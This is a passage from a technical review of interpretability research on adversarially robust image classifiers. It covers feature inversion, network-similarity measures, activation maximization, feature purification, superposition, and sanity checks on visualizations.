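| CIFAR-10, VGG-16, robust | 0.3% | 41.4% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16, standard | 0.0% | 21.9% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, robust | 51.0% | 45.8% | 14.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, standard | 0.0% | 16.3% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16, robust | 55.5% | 55.5% | 11.0% |
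| ImageNet, VGG-16, standard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Random transformations raised recognition rates for most of the standard networks from zero to around 20%. They also raised the rate for the robust VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 from almost nothing to 41%, which would have hidden the failure that the workers noticed. The gap between the robust ResNet-18 and Inception-V3 shrank from 40 points to 14. Researchers who used only this regularizer could reasonably conclude that standard networks partly share human perception and that architecture matters little. Without a regularizer, they would conclude the opposite on both points.

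The adversarial regularizer lowered every network's score to 14% or less. LPIPS was both the objective and the metric used to score the images, and it relies on standard networks, so part of the drop may come from images that fool LPIPS but not people. No workers judged these images. However, the published examples look nothing like their targets, even for a robust ResNet-50, so measurement error is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

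A robust network can therefore give the same representation to the target and to images that people would never confuse with it. Plain gradient descent starting from noise rarely finds such images, but a search designed to find them can. So the survey results show only that people can recognize the images an ordinary search reaches, not that they could recognize every image with the same representation.

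Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing networks without a regularizer, because the adversarial regularizer gives nearly every network the same low score, and regularizers that favor natural-looking images add assumptions of their own. Those assumptions also fail when the target consists of fine detail. For example, a search with these regularizers could not reconstruct random noise, because they suppress the high frequencies that make up the noise.

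### Passing one network's inversions to another

A second network can replace the human judge. If network $b$ produces similar representations for the original photographs and the images inverted through network $a$, then $b$, like $a$, is insensitive to the differences between them. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define a score called Similarity Through Inverted Representations (STIR).

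STIR relies on linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of similarity between two sets of representations. Each set is a matrix with one row per image and one column per activation, after subtracting the mean of every column. For matrices $A$ and $B$,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\|B^\top A\|_F^2}{\|A^\top A\|_F\,\|B^\top B\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and rotating a representation or multiplying it by a constant does not change it. With only one activation on each side, CKA is the squared correlation. Researchers normally apply it to two networks' representations of the same photographs. STIR instead applies it to one network's representations of the photographs $X$ and of their inversions $X'_a$, averaged over repeated samples:

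$$\mathrm{STIR}(b\,|\,a)=\operatorname{mean}\;\mathrm{CKA}\big(R_b(X),\,R_b(X'_a)\big)$$

The STIR score depends on which network produced the inversions, as the two-pixel networks show. Suppose again that $p$ and $q$ vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and that each search starts from another image of the same kind. Inverting through $p+0.02q$ recovers the target's visible content $p$ and leaves most of the source's $q$ in place. The other network, $p+50q$, still responds to that $p$, and STIR is 0.61. Inverting through $p+50q$ barely changes $p$, so the output of $p+0.02q$ depends almost entirely on the source, and STIR is close to zero.

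Nanda and colleagues found a milder form of the same asymmetry in ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. The robust ones were trained with an $\ell_2$ radius of 1. Each comparison used 1,000 training images and inversions that started from random pixels. The third column gives the percentage of inverted images that both networks put in the same class. Ranges cover both directions between two networks that differed only in their random initial weights.

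| Inverted through → tested on | STIR | Same class | CKA on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard → standard | 0.56–0.61 | 34.7–52.1% | 0.97 |
| robust → robust | 0.93–0.94 | 89.1–90.1% | 0.94 |
| robust → standard | 0.51 | 55.5% | 0.54 |
| standard → robust | 0.41 | 14.0% | 0.54 |

On ordinary photographs, the two standard networks look almost interchangeable, and their CKA similarity is even slightly higher than that of the two robust networks. The inverted images show that two standard networks can still differ in which image changes they ignore, while the two robust networks agree on these changes as well as on photographs.

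The degree of robustness also matters. A network trained with a one-step attack reached 34.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 51.5% for one trained with ten steps. STIR was 0.93 when the inversions came from the more robust network and 0.86 when they came from the less robust one. Equally robust networks can still have different invariances. MART is a variant of adversarial training that uses separate loss terms for clean and perturbed images. A network trained with MART had similar accuracy to one trained with ordinary adversarial training, both with and without an attack, but the two shared only moderate invariance, with STIR around 0.5.

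### Whether robust networks converge

Jones and colleagues used a closely related inversion test to compare architectures. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) illustrates the need for it with two imaginary networks, one that recognizes cats by their ears and another that recognizes them by their tails. Most photographs of cats contain both, so the two networks' activations rise and fall together, and CKA rates the networks as similar. Inverting a cat through the tail network, starting from an image of a toucan, should produce a toucan with a cat's tail. The ear network would not respond to that image, which would reveal the difference between the networks.

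The experiment paired each target with a source photograph from another class and ran 2,000 steps of gradient descent with momentum. Across nine architectures trained on ImageNet, the similarity between pairs of architectures, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), averaged 0.67 on ordinary validation photographs and was much lower on inversions. Similarity rose with robustness, even when only one architecture in the pair became more robust.

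This measure differs from STIR, although Jones describes them as the same. STIR compares one network's representations of originals and inversions, whereas Jones compares two networks' representations of the inversions. If network $b$ represented every inversion exactly like its original, STIR would be 1, but Jones's score would equal the two networks' ordinary CKA, which may be well below 1. A low score on his measure can therefore mean either that the networks ignore different changes or that they arrange the same photographs differently.

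Jones and colleagues concluded from these results that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested this claim with three more measures of similarity and two more datasets, and also compared the networks' predictions. They confirmed that representations of inverted images became more alike as robustness increased on every dataset. Predictions on these images also became more alike for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On ordinary images, the representations of ImageNet networks also became more alike, but the trend did not hold consistently for CIFAR-10 or for a version of ImageNet with 100 classes.

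On ordinary images, by contrast, the more robust two networks were, the less often they predicted the same class. Lower accuracy could explain some of this, because robust networks make more mistakes and two networks can be wrong in different ways, but it does not seem to explain all of it. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced the last layer of the most robust ImageNet networks with a newly trained one, accuracy fell, yet the networks generally agreed more often than before, and more often than standard networks. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the last layer, which fits Teterwak and colleagues' view that robust networks' mistakes come from badly placed class boundaries rather than a poor representation.

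### Agreement between networks and agreement with people

When one network recognizes another's inversions, the two share invariances that people may not have. Networks trained on the same photographs, with the same limit on perturbations, could learn to ignore the same features that people see. Results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 suggest that this happens. Nanda and colleagues report that adversarially trained networks of different architectures, including VGG-16, shared a high degree of invariance on that dataset. But in their survey, which used the same dataset, norm and radius, people mostly failed to see the target in a robust VGG-16's inversions.

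Model metamers are images with different pixels but the same representation in some layer of a network. Research on them also found that people often do not see images matched in a standard network's late layers as alike. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) found in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that adversarial training helps networks recognize one another's metamers from early layers.

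Even between networks, the agreement holds only for the images that an ordinary search finds. Nanda and colleagues also searched for images that matched the target in one network while differing from it as much as possible in the other:

$$\min_{x'}\;\|R_a(x')-R_a(x)\|_2-\|R_b(x')-R_b(x)\|_2$$

For two robust ResNet-18s that differed only in their initial weights, this search reduced STIR from about 0.94 to between 0.08 and 0.10, nearly as low as for two standard networks.

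## Activation maximization without regularizers

Feature inversion matches all of a network's activations at once, so even a perfect reconstruction doesn't show whether any single activation has its own meaning. Activation maximization tests this more directly by raising one activation at a time.

### Maximizing one neuron at a time

Engstrom and colleagues used the networks from their inversion experiments and added a standard VGG-16, an older convolutional architecture that earlier work had found easier to visualize than other standard networks. For each neuron in the penultimate layer, they ran 200 gradient ascent steps of size 1, without regularizers. They started from noise, a grey image or randomly chosen photographs. If each step had length 1, the image could move up to 200 from its starting point. Spread evenly, that distance would change every pixel value by about half the brightness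 range, which is enough to replace a photograph completely.

On the robust ResNet-50, the ascent produced easily recognizable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs. On the standard ResNet-50, it raised the activation as intended, but the images looked meaningless. Many resembled the starting image, and the rest contained abstract patterns that were hard to make out. Engstrom and colleagues describe this as a failure of standard networks in general, and show images from the standard VGG-16 alongside those from the ResNet-50. Results were similar on the full ImageNet and Restricted ImageNet.

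They also compared the robust network's images with regularized ones from standard networks. For GoogLeNet, they reproduced images by Olah and colleagues, who had found no particularly meaningful ideas behind this layer's neurons, even with regularizers. For VGG-16, they visualized the first four neurons using random shifts and rotations. The regularized images looked better than the unregularized ones from standard networks, but Engstrom and colleagues judged them far less recognizable than the robust network's.

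The networks in this comparison differ in several ways besides robustness. The robust network was a ResNet-50, mostly trained on nine broad classes, while GoogLeNet and VGG-16 have different architectures. Regularized images from the standard ResNet-50, trained on the same data, would have isolated the effect of robustness. Even so, the GoogLeNet images show that noise is only part of the problem, since a regularizer can remove noise but can't give a neuron a clear meaning it doesn't have.

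### Two checks on the images

Engstrom and colleagues maximized the same neurons starting from several photographs and from noise, because a recognizable image could depend on the starting point. On the robust network, each neuron produced the same concept from every starting point. Random noise contains no animal parts for the search to exaggerate, so the pattern must come from the network.

They also looked for the concept in real photographs. For two randomly chosen neurons, they maximized the activation starting from a grey image, then compared the result with the three test photographs that activated the neuron most and the three that activated it least. The pattern in the generated image also appeared in the photographs with the highest activations. The comparison matters because the search can reach images unlike any in the data, and a neuron's response to those images may not explain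 its response to photographs.

The two checks support each other, but Engstrom and colleagues did not count how many of the 2,048 neurons produced a recognizable pattern or ask people to name the patterns. Some of the published examples show randomly chosen neurons and others show selected ones. The random examples make it unlikely that only a few neurons produce recognizable patterns, but the share could still be well below 100%.

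### Adding a feature to a photograph

If the search starts from a photograph and stops early, it adds the neuron's pattern while leaving most of the original in place. Engstrom and colleagues call this feature manipulation. They stopped at the first step $t$ at which the chosen coordinate $i$ exceeded every other coordinate:

$$R(x_t)_i > \max_{j\ne i} R(x_t)_j$$

They used this rule to add stripes and red limbs to randomly chosen photographs, and the additions blended in well. Earlier methods based on standard networks worked mainly on images with centred objects or allowed only a few kinds of change. Image-to-image translation, which can turn horses into zebras, needs a separate dataset and model for each task.

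The stopping rule is a heuristic that depends on the scale of the activations. If one neuron rarely exceeds 0.5 on photographs while others often reach 2, the search has to raise that neuron to 2, four times its usual maximum, before it can stop. The photograph may change a great deal in the process, and the rule does not measure how much of the original remains.

### From input gradients to visible patterns

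The robust network's images probably look different because its gradients do. Let $g_i=\nabla_x R(x)_i$ be the gradient of neuron $i$ with respect to the pixels. For a small change $\delta$,

$$R(x+\delta)_i\approx R(x)_i+g_i^\top\delta,\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}g_i^\top\delta=\varepsilon\|g_i\|_2$$

The change that achieves this maximum points along $g_i$, as does the first step of activation maximization. The search therefore begins with whatever small change affects the neuron most. In a standard network, this change is usually a faint pattern of the kind that adversarial examples exploit. Zhu and Cangelosi use activation maximization to generate adversarial examples for a standard ResNet and a standard vision transformer.

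To see the effect on the image, we can treat each two-pixel network's output as a neuron, start from $(0,0)$ and move a distance of 1 along the gradient. The neuron $p+50q$ produces the image $(0.02, 1.00)$, which is almost entirely faint pattern. The neuron $p+0.02q$ produces $(1.00, 0.02)$, which is almost entirely visible content. Multiplying either neuron by a positive constant would change the length of its gradient but not the image, so the image depends on how sensitive the neuron is to $p$ relative to $q$.

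Adversarial training changes this balance through the loss. To first order, an attack of length $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_2$, where

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial R_i}\,g_i$$

To keep this increase small and still classify correctly, the network has to respond less to faint patterns while continuing to respond to visible content. This should make the gradients of its neurons look more like visible content.

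However, the training penalizes the weighted sum of the gradients, not each one separately. Suppose that one neuron computes $p+50q$, another computes $p-50q$, and the last layer adds them. The sum is $2p$, which doesn't depend on $q$, but maximizing either neuron alone gives an image that is almost entirely $q$. Real networks have room for such cancellation. On Restricted ImageNet, the last layer computes nine logits from 2,048 activations, so the activations can change in at least 2,039 independent directions without affecting any logit. Robust predictions therefore don't guarantee readable neurons, but the experiments suggest that training doesn't usually produce such cancellation.

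The argument also doesn't explain how the gradient could keep pointing towards visible content far beyond the training radius of 3, as it must when the search can move a distance of up to 200. An explanation based on the network's weights could account for this, because the weights are the same wherever the search goes.

### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) propose such an explanation in *Feature Purification*. They argue that standard training finds mostly good features but leaves a small, fragile addition in each neuron's weights, and that adversarial training mainly removes this addition. They prove this for a simple kind of network and data.

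In their data model, each image is a combination of a few building blocks:

$$x=Mz+\xi,\qquad y=\operatorname{sign}(w^{*\top}z)$$

The columns $M_1,\dots,M_d$ of the matrix $M$ are the pure features, and they are orthogonal to one another. The vector $z$ gives the strength of each feature. Only about $s$ of its $d$ entries are nonzero, where $s<\sqrt d$. The vector $\xi$ is noise, which may be larger than the rest of the image. The label $y$ is binary, and every feature has a similar influence on it through the weights $w^*$.

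A neuron in the first layer multiplies the image by a weight vector $w$. After standard training, many neurons have weights of roughly this form, leaving out constants:

$$w\approx M_j+\frac{s}{d}\sum_{j'\ne j}w^*_{j'}M_{j'}$$

The first term is a single pure feature. The second, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, contains a tiny amount of nearly every other feature. The mixture builds up because each step of gradient descent moves the weights toward directions that agree with the label on average, and the sum of all features weighted by $w^*$ is such a direction. Gradient descent therefore keeps adding some of this sum to every neuron, even one that starts out as a pure feature.

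The mixture barely changes the neuron's input on ordinary images because each image contains only a few features. If $d=10{,}000$, $s=25$, the constants and the weights $w^*$ are 1, and we ignore the noise, each feature in the mixture has a weight of 0.0025. An image of length 1 might contain 25 features of strength 0.2 with random signs, and the mixture would typically change the neuron's input by about 0.0025. An attack of length 1 can instead add 0.01 of every feature, all with the same sign, which changes the input by about 0.25, a hundred times as much.

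The mixture matters little on the images used in standard training, so standard training does little to remove it. Adversarial training adds images on which the mixture matters more, and so removes it. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that this makes their network robust to every perturbation within a certain radius, while its weights change only slightly. They conclude that adversarial training neither learns new robust features nor discards the old ones.

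The theory fits activation maximization well, because the gradient of an active first-layer neuron is its weight vector. Without the mixture, the search would produce the pure feature, however far it travelled. But the theory explains only part of the noise. In the numerical example, the mixture has length about 0.25 and the pure feature has length 1, so even the standard neuron would give a mostly clean image. As $d$ grows, the mixture shrinks further relative to the feature. In images from deep standard networks, however, noise often dominates. Small mixtures might compound from layer to layer, but Allen-Zhu and Li leave the theory of deeper networks to future work.

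Their experiments visualized neurons in several layers of AlexNet and ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, using 2,000 gradient steps from a random image. The adversarially trained networks gave much more meaningful images than the normally trained ones. The search did include a weak regularizer, which pulled the image towards a uniform colour, usually grey, but it was the same for both kinds of network.

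In the most informative experiment, they first trained a ResNet-34 adversarially, then froze the layers below a chosen one and gave the remaining layers new random weights. They trained these layers normally and then adversarially, and visualized the chosen layer after each stage. Its neurons gave purer images after the adversarial stage. Since the layers below had not changed, the difference must come from the chosen layer's own weights. The robust lower layers were not enough to protect the network, since its accuracy under attack was 0% after the normal stage.

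The weights in these experiments also changed only moderately. For most neurons, the cosine similarity between the weights before and after the adversarial stage was around 0.8 or more. However, Allen-Zhu and Li stopped this stage as soon as accuracy had recovered, because longer training could have changed individual neurons too much. This stopping point partly explains why the change was moderate.

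The proof covers a two-layer network with two classes, fixed output weights and thresholds that follow a preset schedule, which is much simpler than a ResNet-50 trained on photographs. It also assumes that features occur independently, which is rarely true of photographs, where fur and ears tend to appear together. In the proof, adversarial training starts from a network that has already had standard training, whereas in practice it usually starts from random weights. Allen-Zhu and Li expect training from random weights to avoid the mixtures from the outset, but they do not prove it. They prove that the mixtures no longer make the network vulnerable after adversarial training, but not exactly which features remain.

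### Neurons with several meanings

Removing noise from a neuron's gradient does not ensure that the neuron responds to only one thing. A common explanation for neurons that respond to several things is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in its activations. Each feature then slightly activates others, which is called interference. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that attacks exploit this overlap by slightly activating many interfering features. If so, adversarial training should reduce superposition and make neurons easier to interpret.

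Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on a toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per unit, and interference was about twice as strong in the standard model as in the robust one. The true features of real networks are unknown, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ImageNet classifiers with perturbation radii of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active units, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other cause. But activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not the features overlap. They suggest that reduced superposition explains the readable neurons that Engstrom and colleagues found, but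 they did not examine individual neurons.

Elimadi (2026, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*) used the same toy model to test which features disappear. The data contained 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and the strong ones were 30 times as large. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, including two at which the standard model kept all 100 features. However, the data made this outcome likely. The attack's length was 10% of the average input length, or roughly five to eight times the size of a single active weak feature, so an attack could easily overwhelm any weak feature that the model kept.

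This also helps explain why Elimadi's model drops features while Allen-Zhu and Li's network keeps them. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, every active feature is larger than the perturbations the network has to withstand, so no feature is too weak to keep. Photographs probably contain both strong features and ones too weak to keep, but we can't learn the proportions from either toy model.

Measurements on trained classifiers point in both directions. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer effectively uses. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation, the number of effective features is

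$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

Eight equally active features give $F=8$, and $F$ falls if a few dominate. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. Adversarial training raised $F$ when the task was easy for the network's size and lowered it when the task was hard. With two classes, $F$ rose to as much as twice its original value, while with ten it fell by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers but rose up to fourfold in the deep ones.

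The increase in deep layers is a problem for the superposition explanation, because Engstrom and colleagues found their readable neurons at the end of the network. The increase is still compatible with Gorton and Lewis's result, since they studied ImageNet, a much harder task than CIFAR-10. But Engstrom and colleagues obtained similar images on the full ImageNet and on the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet. If task difficulty determines whether superposition rises or falls, it may have changed differently in those two networks, even though both had readable neurons. Bereska and colleagues suggest that robust networks may replace shortcuts with richer features closer to human ones, but they did not measure how readable the features were. They caution that their feature counts are useful for comparisons, not as literal totals.

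A neuron can respond to several features even without superposition. If a network stores two features, $a$ and $b$, in two neurons that compute $a+b$ and $a-b$, the directions do not interfere and the last layer can recover both features exactly, but each neuron responds to both. The need for robust predictions gives the network no obvious reason to compute $a$ and $b$ in separate neurons instead. The activation function might, because it acts on each neuron individually. One could test this by maximizing random combinations of neurons in a robust network. If the resulting images were as recognizable as those from single neurons, individual neurons would have no special role.

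Mixed neurons also limit what Engstrom and colleagues' checks can establish. Maximizing a neuron that computes $a+b$ would add both features to every starting image, so the neuron would pass the consistency check. A viewer might then give the combination a single name. "Red limbs", for example, could be one feature or a colour and a body part together. If a neuron instead responds to whichever of two features is stronger, the starting image can determine which one the search develops. The consistent results make this kind of response less likely for the neurons shown, but a few starting images could miss a less common response. The three most activating photographs could also miss it if one feature activates the neuron much more strongly than the other.

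Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune addressed this problem for standard networks in 2016 with multifaceted feature visualization. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the method as producing a separate image for each type of feature that activates a neuron. Nguyen and colleagues found that neurons in late layers often respond to several types, such as different views of the same object. Engstrom and colleagues did not run a comparable search on robust networks.

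Scoring individual neurons would help to show how many have a clear meaning. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2019) counted the neurons whose responses matched labelled concepts in Broden, a collection of annotated images. In normally trained networks, far fewer neurons matched a concept when the images were adversarial, while the neurons of adversarially trained networks were more consistent. The training also included an extra loss that rewarded consistency, so adversarial training may not explain all of the difference. The score also measures whether a neuron keeps its meaning under attack, not whether robust networks have more neurons with a single clear meaning on ordinary photographs.

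## Which priors remain when no regularizer is used

Engstrom and colleagues write that they "avoid the use of such priors or regularizers altogether", and that their visualizations are therefore "fully based on the model itself". But they also call robustness a prior in their paper's title, and in the conclusion they describe adversarial training as a way of giving the network a "human prior". These claims are compatible because the first is about the image search, which has no regularizer, and the second is about training, which builds in the assumption that people overlook small changes to pixels. They compare this to the assumption in convolutional layers that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

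Adversarial training changes the features themselves, so the pictures and the classifications depend on the same assumption. This is an advantage over putting the assumption in the search with a smoothness penalty, which changes the pictures but not how the network classifies photographs.

### Choices that still shape the image

Several other choices can favour some images over others. The table lists them for the 2019 experiments, along with whether the robust and standard networks shared them.

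| Choice | Setting | What it favours | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| norm and radius | $\ell_2$, 3 | features that survive small changes | no |
| training images | ImageNet or Restricted ImageNet | patterns common in those photographs | yes |
| architecture | ResNet-50 | local patterns that can appear anywhere | yes |
| pixel range | 0 to 1 | brightness values that a photograph can have | yes |
| step rule | gradient steps of size 1 | results close to the source in Euclidean distance | yes |
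| starting image | photograph, noise or grey | source content that the network ignores | yes |

A choice shared by both networks cannot by itself explain why the adversarially trained one gives recognizable images and the standard one gives noise. The comparison is cleanest on Restricted ImageNet, where both networks had the same training schedule. For the full ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues used a pretrained standard network from PyTorch, so its training may have differed in ways other than the lack of adversarial training.

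The norm and radius only roughly describe which changes people overlook. A change of length 3 is almost invisible when spread over the whole image. A change of the same length can also brighten a patch of 32 by 32 pixels by about 14 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, which a person could easily see against a plain background, or turn three black pixels white.

Shared choices can still greatly affect the result. In Nanda and colleagues' tests, one robust network scored far lower when its training images were not randomly altered. The step rule can matter as much. Ordinary gradient descent changes each pixel value in proportion to its gradient, whereas many attacks use only the gradient's sign and change every value by the same amount. In the robust two-pixel network, $R=p+0.02q$, with source $(0,0)$ and target $(3,0)$, ordinary steps lead to $(3.00,0.06)$ and sign steps to $(2.94,2.94)$. Neither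 search has a regularizer, and both results match the target's representation, but the second image contains as much of the pattern $q$ as of the visible content $p$.

### The faithfulness argument

The argument for unregularized pictures is that a regularizer adds content that the network does not encode. The search on a robust network uses no regularizer, so by this argument everything in the picture must come from the network.

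The first premise is true of some pictures and false of others. Suppose a standard network has the representation $R=p+50q$, where $p$ measures visible content and $q$ measures a faint pattern of the kind an attack adds. Suppose also that a regularized search favours visible content by changing $p$ 22,500 times as much as $q$ for the same gradient. If the target is $(3,0)$, a search starting from $(0,0)$ ends at $(2.7,0.006)$, which is nearly right, so the regularizer has helped to recover content that did influence the representation. But the target $(0,0.06)$, a blank image with only the faint pattern added, also has $R=3$. The search therefore returns $(2.7,0.006)$ again, which shows visible content that this target does not contain.

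The second premise is true only in the sense that the objective has no extra term and the search adds no transformations. The starting image and the step rule still affect the picture, so the premise is not enough to establish the conclusion. Repeating the search from several starting images can reveal traces of any one of them, but it doesn't remove the influence of the step rule.

Even a picture that comes entirely from the network may reveal little about how the network handles photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose feature visualization shows a donut. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the images that occur during a visualization search, with 99.49% accuracy. The classifier makes the unit copy an existing feather unit on photographs and an existing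 donut unit on search images. Doing this to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, a convolutional classifier, reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second method needed no classifier. Feature visualizations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added filters that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the range that photographs produce. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualizations, while the network's accuracy did not change.

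Geirhos and colleagues also examined networks they had not manipulated, and there too, feature visualizations mostly activated different intermediate units than photographs did. Their experiments used standard networks and regularized visualizations. Adversarial training might reduce the problem, but its loss doesn't rule it out, because activation maximization can change an image far more than the perturbations used in training do. Engstrom and colleagues compare visualizations with the photographs that most activate the same neuron, a check that would expose the feather unit. This check supports their interpretation of the neurons more directly than the absence of a regularizer does.

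### Untrained networks as controls

If architecture alone can produce natural-looking images, a good picture may depend little on what a network has learned. *Deep Image Prior* is the best-known evidence that architecture alone can do this. Besides inverting networks, Ulyanov and colleagues used their untrained generator to restore damaged images, fitting it only to the image being restored. On nine colour photographs with added noise, the restored images reached a PSNR of 31.00 dB after averaging over late steps and two runs. Two established methods that also need no training scored 31.42 and 30.26 dB. On fourfold enlargement of small images, the generator scored 29.90 dB on a standard test set, compared with 28.43 dB for ordinary interpolation and 32.10 dB for a trained network.

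The generator can represent almost any image, including noise, so its prior comes from which images gradient descent fits first. It fitted a photograph much faster than it fitted white noise or the same photograph with its pixels shuffled. Optimization therefore has to stop before the generator also fits the flaws in its target. With a heavily compressed photograph, the generator had recovered most of the content after 2,400 steps, but by 50,000 steps it had also reproduced the compression artifacts.

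Later work narrowed down which part of the architecture matters. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) describes the same preference for photographs over noise in a much simpler generator, whose trainable filters each cover only one pixel. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior*, Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues (2019) proved that the prior approaches a stationary Gaussian process as the number of channels grows to infinity, so that the correlation between two pixels depends only on their relative position. In that limit, the architecture specifies how pixels are expected to vary together, much like a hand-made regularizer.

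A plain pixel search optimizes the image directly, without a generator, so the only architecture involved is the classifier's. Gradients reach the pixels through the classifier's convolutions, which could impose some structure. Convolutions alone are not enough to produce a structured image, however, because the standard ResNet-50 has the same ones as the robust ResNet-50 and gives noise.

He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, tested the classifier's architecture directly, and their result complicates a simple account of robustness. They inverted VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, with trained weights and with random weights. Each search started from white noise and minimized the mismatch between activations, with no regularizer. The untrained network gave accurate reconstructions from every convolutional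 and pooling layer. The search could rarely recover even the contours from the trained network's fifth and last pooling layer. For one late convolutional layer, the untrained network gave better results within 100 steps than the trained network gave after 2,000, and doubling the number of steps for the trained network did not help.

For each layer, He and colleagues drew several sets of random weights and kept the one that best reconstructed a photograph of a monkey. However, unselected random weights also gave smaller reconstruction errors than trained weights, so selection doesn't explain the advantage of random weights. *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) reports a similar result with trained decoders, which reconstructed images better from a random network than from a trained one.

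Plain gradient descent can therefore invert an untrained network, at least from its convolutional layers, so good inversions alone are not evidence of human-like features. The results also suggest that standard training makes these layers harder to invert, and that adversarial training may partly prevent this as well as teach the network better features.

The untrained network did much worse near the output. Reconstructions from its first two fully connected layers, the second of which is the penultimate layer, showed only rough contours. Engstrom and colleagues obtained recognizable images from the penultimate layer of a robust ResNet-50, so adversarial training probably adds something there that random weights do not. But a ResNet has no comparable stack of fully connected layers, so a proper test would invert an untrained ResNet-50 with the same search.

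### Randomized-weight checks

Engstrom and colleagues also argue that explanations designed to look appealing often have little to do with the model, citing *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). A saliency map marks the pixels in a photograph that seem to matter for a classification. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained Inception-v3 with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checked whether the maps changed. In another test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels.

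Maps based on the plain gradient changed both when layers were randomized and when the network was trained on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps changed somewhat when the network was trained on shuffled labels, but they still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

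A one-layer network shows how a convincing map can arise without learning. It applies one random 3 by 3 filter $w$ across a grey image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. With $a_{ij}=1$ where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere, the derivative of the output with respect to one pixel is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

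In a uniform region, the $a$ values are usually all the same, so the derivative is constant. At an edge they differ and the derivative changes, which makes the object's outline visible even though the filter is random.

These results are a good reason to distrust appearance, but they support Engstrom and colleagues' point only indirectly. Guided backpropagation alters the gradient rather than restricting an image search, and Adebayo and colleagues tested no feature visualizations. Whether a method passes the test can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that guided backpropagation did distinguish trained from random networks.

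Engstrom and colleagues did not randomize the weights of their robust networks. Their comparison with a standard network partly separates the effect of the weights from that of the architecture, since the two networks shared an architecture but produced completely different images. A full test with randomized weights would be more informative for activation maximization than for feature inversion. An untrained network can preserve a photograph fed into it, but it has no obvious source for stripes or red limbs when the search starts from noise.

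### Robust pictures and standard networks

These pictures may be faithful to the robust network but may still be irrelevant to someone who wants to understand a standard network, because the robust network has different weights and lower accuracy. The clean stripes in them do not explain why the standard network mistook one animal for another. A regularized picture of the standard network has faults, but it is at least made from the network being studied.

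One reply is that Engstrom and colleagues propose robust training as a way to learn better representations, not as a way to explain standard networks. Anyone who uses the robust network can inspect it directly. This answers the objection for people willing to accept the loss of accuracy, but not for those who have to explain a standard network already in use.

A stronger reply is that the robust network shows a cleaned-up version of the standard network's features. Allen-Zhu and Li's results support this when adversarial training starts from a standard network, but Engstrom and colleagues trained their standard and robust networks separately. FARE comes closer to making a readable copy of a standard network because it trains a robust CLIP encoder to reproduce the original encoder's embeddings.

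Nanda and colleagues' cross-tests are evidence against extending this reply to separately trained networks. A standard ResNet-18 often classified images inverted through a robust ResNet-18 differently than the robust network did. The standard network evidently responds to differences that the robust network ignores, and those differences may cause its mistakes.

### Recognizable images from standard CLIP

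A better search on the standard network itself would avoid this objection. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, report recognizable images from standard CLIP models without a trained generator. They write the image as a sum of components $P_r$ at resolutions from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224, and adjust all the components together:

$$x=\frac12+\frac12\tanh\Big(\sum_r U_r P_r\Big)$$

Here $U_r$ enlarges component $r$ to full size, and the tanh function keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. The search maximizes the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the embedding of a text prompt or a photograph. Each of its 100 steps averages gradients over three CLIP models and over 32 copies of the image, altered by shifts of up to 56 pixels and added noise.

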